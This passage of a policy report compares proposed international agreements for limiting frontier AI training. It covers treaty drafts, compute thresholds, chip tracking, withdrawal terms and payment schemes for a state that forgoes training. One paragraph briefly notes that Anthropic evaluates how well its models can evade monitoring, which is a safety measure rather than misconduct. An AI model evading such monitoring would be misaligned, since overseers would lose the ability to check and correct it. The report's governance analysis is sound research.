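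The draft relies more on exclusion than on payment. Only members could own or run large clusters of AI chips, and outsiders would face export controls and possibly sanctions. The authors mention security and access to AI infrastructure as incentives but don't specify amounts. The United States and China, rather than smaller members, would pay for the central inspection body, at least at first.

Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility. It would have to update its register of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites.

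Under another proposal, middle powers would form a coalition against superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. The agreement would take effect once members had at least 20 per cent of the world's output and 20 per cent of its population. Members would accept checks like those in MIRI's draft but receive no payment. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, restrict AI services supplied by them, and punish dangerous research with agreed penalties that escalate to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

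Belfield proposes a chips agreement that would ban only unsupervised training. A state's regulators would make companies report and assess large training runs, and an international agency would certify the regulators. Belfield thinks suppliers could enforce this by withholding chips, because one to three companies control many of the steps in making AI chips. By comparison, each item on the main nuclear export control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Checks would begin with a registry of numbered chips and then include random audits. Auditors might also send coded challenges to random chips, since a chip busy with an undeclared run could answer late.

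Dennis and colleagues give the fullest list of possible payments, though these are not specifically for forgoing training. Besides money, computing power and model access, the list includes shares in AI companies, a global development fund, data and skilled staff. They suggest making benefits conditional on following safety rules. The list also includes open-weight models, but these cannot be made conditional because a state that breaks its promise can still download them.

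*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out Plan A, describes a deal that offers knowledge instead of money. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, AI research becomes transparent and many countries catch up to near the frontier. A small gap between those countries and the frontier is therefore one of the plan's aims.

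### The gap each proposal expects

MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, they expect the next closest country to take a couple of years. That estimate may be too long if the country can start from a downloaded model. They accept in their notes that nobody can stop people using weights that are already public, which is why the draft agreement limits further training. But the limit binds only members, so a country outside the agreement could continue training the best open-weight model, although it would still have to learn how.

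Belfield's scheme assumes that training keeps getting more expensive. A run in 2030 might use 2 × 10²⁹ operations and five gigawatts of power, which no open-source group could afford, so open-weight models would fall far behind. Belfield concedes that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed. Even then, chips would keep some of their value as a reward, because a state needs them to run open-weight models. This makes chips a more robust reward than model access when open-weight models are close behind, though that is an inference.

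The middle-power proposal assumes that whoever automates AI research first will gain a lead that only grows. But joining is cheap while open-weight models remain close behind closed ones. At the usual $1 billion for each month of the gap, the rich state would lose $4 billion if it had to replace American closed models with open-weight models four months behind, and $18 billion if they were 18 months behind. A small gap also weakens the coalition's sanctions, because outsiders can use free models in place of any software it withholds.

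### Why "frontier training" is hard to define

A promise not to match the most capable models is hard to enforce, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training. Most proposals therefore limit the number of operations used in training. MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit capabilities but see no way to predict them reliably.

Evidence from Anthropic shows that operations can be a poor measure of capability. Kaplan (2026) released the company's training data on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that many used far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

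No single compute limit separates frontier training from the rest. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, but a treaty with that limit would have missed most of the year's Claude models. A limit of 10²⁵ would cover a repeat of GPT-4, which is now more than three years old, and MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would cover even South Korea's A.X K1.

Any fixed limit also loosens with time. MIRI's researchers use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four years. The rich state could match today's frontier with 31 per cent fewer operations if it trained four months later, and 81 per cent fewer if it trained 18 months later. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to review limits at least once a year and as often as every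 couple of months. A limit would become three times looser between yearly reviews and about 20 per cent looser between reviews two months apart.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies set limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The comparison between OpenAI's models is rough because the test conditions differed.

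Anthropic prefers to combine tests of finished models with estimates of how well those models can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They can judge projects they know about, but a payer also has to worry about projects that a state hides.

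In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose measuring how a company divides its computing power between improving capabilities and other work. In their example, slowing down means cutting the share for capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent. They argue that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

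Even a 6 per cent error could hide a large training run. Under MIRI's fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100 chips take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. If the rich state has 100,000 such chips, 6 per cent of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months, and the whole cluster could do it in 12 days. Experiments and preparation would add time, but yearly inspections would still be too slow.

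*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" models may not include the strongest ones, and guesses that Fable 5 could have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The figures undermine limits on operations more than they undermine chip tracking, because a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would still occupy about 3,200 H100 chips for a year. MIRI's researchers think inspectors could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily but are unsure about clusters of 1,000, so detection of a 3,200-chip cluster would be uncertain.

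### Terms for leaving

Finke proposes an agreement that limits training for five years, with a possible two-year extension. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this notice period because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, and members need time to respond if an outsider starts building one.

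How far one state leads the others affects which conditions they would accept. Finke argues that a state well ahead of its rivals can insist on conditions tied to the real danger, such as progress in safety research, even if they are hard to verify. A state with a narrow lead is less able to insist on these and might prefer a fixed end date, which anyone can check. The gap between open-weight and closed models matters more to a state that would never have led, such as the rich one.

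If that gap is four months, the rich state can give notice and wait without falling far behind. By the time it is free to train, open-weight models will have reached the level closed models had when it gave notice. If the gap is 18 months and the state has given up its data centre, the right to leave is worth much less, because the state would first have to build a new one. A payer, however, would worry more if the state kept its cluster, because four months' notice would then be most of the warning the payer got.

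If developers stopped publishing open weights, a recipient probably could not rely on general treaty law to leave the agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it. This change is foreseeable, so the recipient would need an explicit clause allowing it to leave.

### Five designs for the same state

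The comparison uses the same figures as the original example. The rich state's own models would be three months behind the frontier, a month is worth $1 billion to the state and $1.5 billion to the payer, not training saves $1 billion, and verification costs $3 billion. Suppose also that accepting inspectors costs the state another $1 billion in disruption and lost secrecy, and that getting caught brings other penalties worth $9 billion.

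With a gap of four months, the state gives up nothing once its savings are counted. It would probably abstain anyway and has no reason to cheat, so none of the designs adds any restraint. With a gap of 18 months, the state gives up $14 billion and the payer gains $22.5 billion from its restraint.

| Design (illustrative, $ billion for one year) | Payer's cost, 4 months | Payer's cost, 18 months | Chance of detection needed, 18 months | State's loss if others break their promise, 4 months | State's loss if others break their promise, 18 months | Extra restraint at 18 months? |
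|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 4 | 18 | 0.37 | 1 | 15 | Yes |
| Guaranteed access to closed models | 3 | 3 | 0 if the state trusts the guarantee | 1 | 15 | Yes, if fear of a cutoff was its reason to train |
| Payment for inspection only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Gap guarantee | 4 | 18 | 0.37 | 1 | 15 | Yes |
| No payment, shared verification | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.61 | 2.5 | 16.5 | Yes, if others show restraint too |

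Dennis and colleagues include both cash and model access among their options, but using them to buy restraint in training is this report's inference. The inspection payment is closest to Belfield's scheme. Shared verification without payment comes from MIRI's draft and Plan A. The gap guarantee, which pays the state more if the gap widens, is inferred from the earlier formulas.

A **flat payment** covers the state's forgone value and the cost of accepting inspectors, but the amount is right only for the gap on the day of signing. If the parties agree on $1 billion when the gap is four months and it then grows to 18 months, the state has an uncompensated loss of $14 billion. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to 0.58, compared with 0.37 for a payment based on an 18-month gap.

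**Guaranteed access.** If the state pays normal prices for the models, the payer's only direct cost is verification. The state also gets better models than it could have trained. This is no problem for a payer that mainly fears the race, but it defeats the purpose for one that fears the state's capabilities, because the state ends up three months ahead of where it would have been alone. At the assumed prices, this harms such a payer by $4.5 billion, unless safeguards and the power to cut off access remove the danger.

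The June 2026 shutdown showed why a state might not trust the guarantee. With an 18-month gap, a secret model would cost $1 billion to train and be worth $15 billion to the state during a year-long cutoff. If the state expected not to be caught, training one as insurance would be worth the cost once the yearly risk of such a cutoff exceeded one in 15. With a four-month gap, the model would never be worth more than it cost.

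**Paying only for inspection** lets the state keep training if it declares what it is doing, so it has little reason to hide anything and little to lose if the payer defaults. If open-weight models were 18 months behind the frontier, the state would train openly. The payer gets information without restraining the state's training. That could still be worth buying while the gap is small, since a verification system takes years to build.

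Under shared verification, the $1.5 billion cost covers half of the checks but excludes what the payer gives up by limiting its own developers, which could be far more. The state must value other countries' restraint at more than $2.5 billion with a four-month gap, or $16.5 billion with an 18-month gap. Cheating is also harder to deter because the state has no payment to lose.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that mutual control over computing under Plan A would make it easy for the United States or China to cripple the other's economy, though its own would be crippled in return. The side that depended less on AI chips might think this worthwhile. A smaller state that handed over similar control without getting any itself would be even more exposed.

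### Tying payment to the gap

Under the gap guarantee, the payer gives the state $1 billion for accepting inspectors and another $1 billion for each month of the gap beyond the fourth, so most of the money is due only when the state is giving up something valuable.

If the gap stays at four months, the payer spends $4 billion on restraint it would have got anyway. If the gap grows to 18 months, the payer gains a net $4.5 billion. The deal is therefore worth signing if the payer puts the chance of the gap growing that much above 47 per cent. If a simple chip register could replace full inspections while the gap was small, reducing the total cost in the four-month case to $1 billion, the break-even chance would fall to 18 per cent. The payer could also wait and make an offer once the gap had widened, but by then the state might have started training, and the checks would not be ready.

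The parties would have to agree in advance on how to measure the gap. Open-weight models lag about four months further on private benchmarks than on public ones, so the choice of benchmarks could change the payment by about $4 billion. Finke's idea of a new organisation to settle difficult conditions after signing could also help, provided that neither side controlled the tests.

A payer could try to reduce its bill by asking its companies to delay new closed models, which would make the gap look smaller. It could also publish the weights of an older closed model. That would actually help the state, so the contract could count it as payment, like the shared discoveries in Stafford and Trager's bargain. A payer worried about misuse would probably prefer to pay cash, since it could never recall the weights.

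The guarantee would be better suited to states that use open-weight models than to states whose companies publish the leading ones. China could widen the gap by stopping its developers from publishing their models, then claim the payment.

The guarantee's main weakness is that the largest payments fall due when the state's threat to resume training is weakest. The payer could make its promise more credible by depositing the $14 billion with a third party at the start. If it could earn 4 percentage points more a year elsewhere, the deposit would cost it about $0.6 billion a year.
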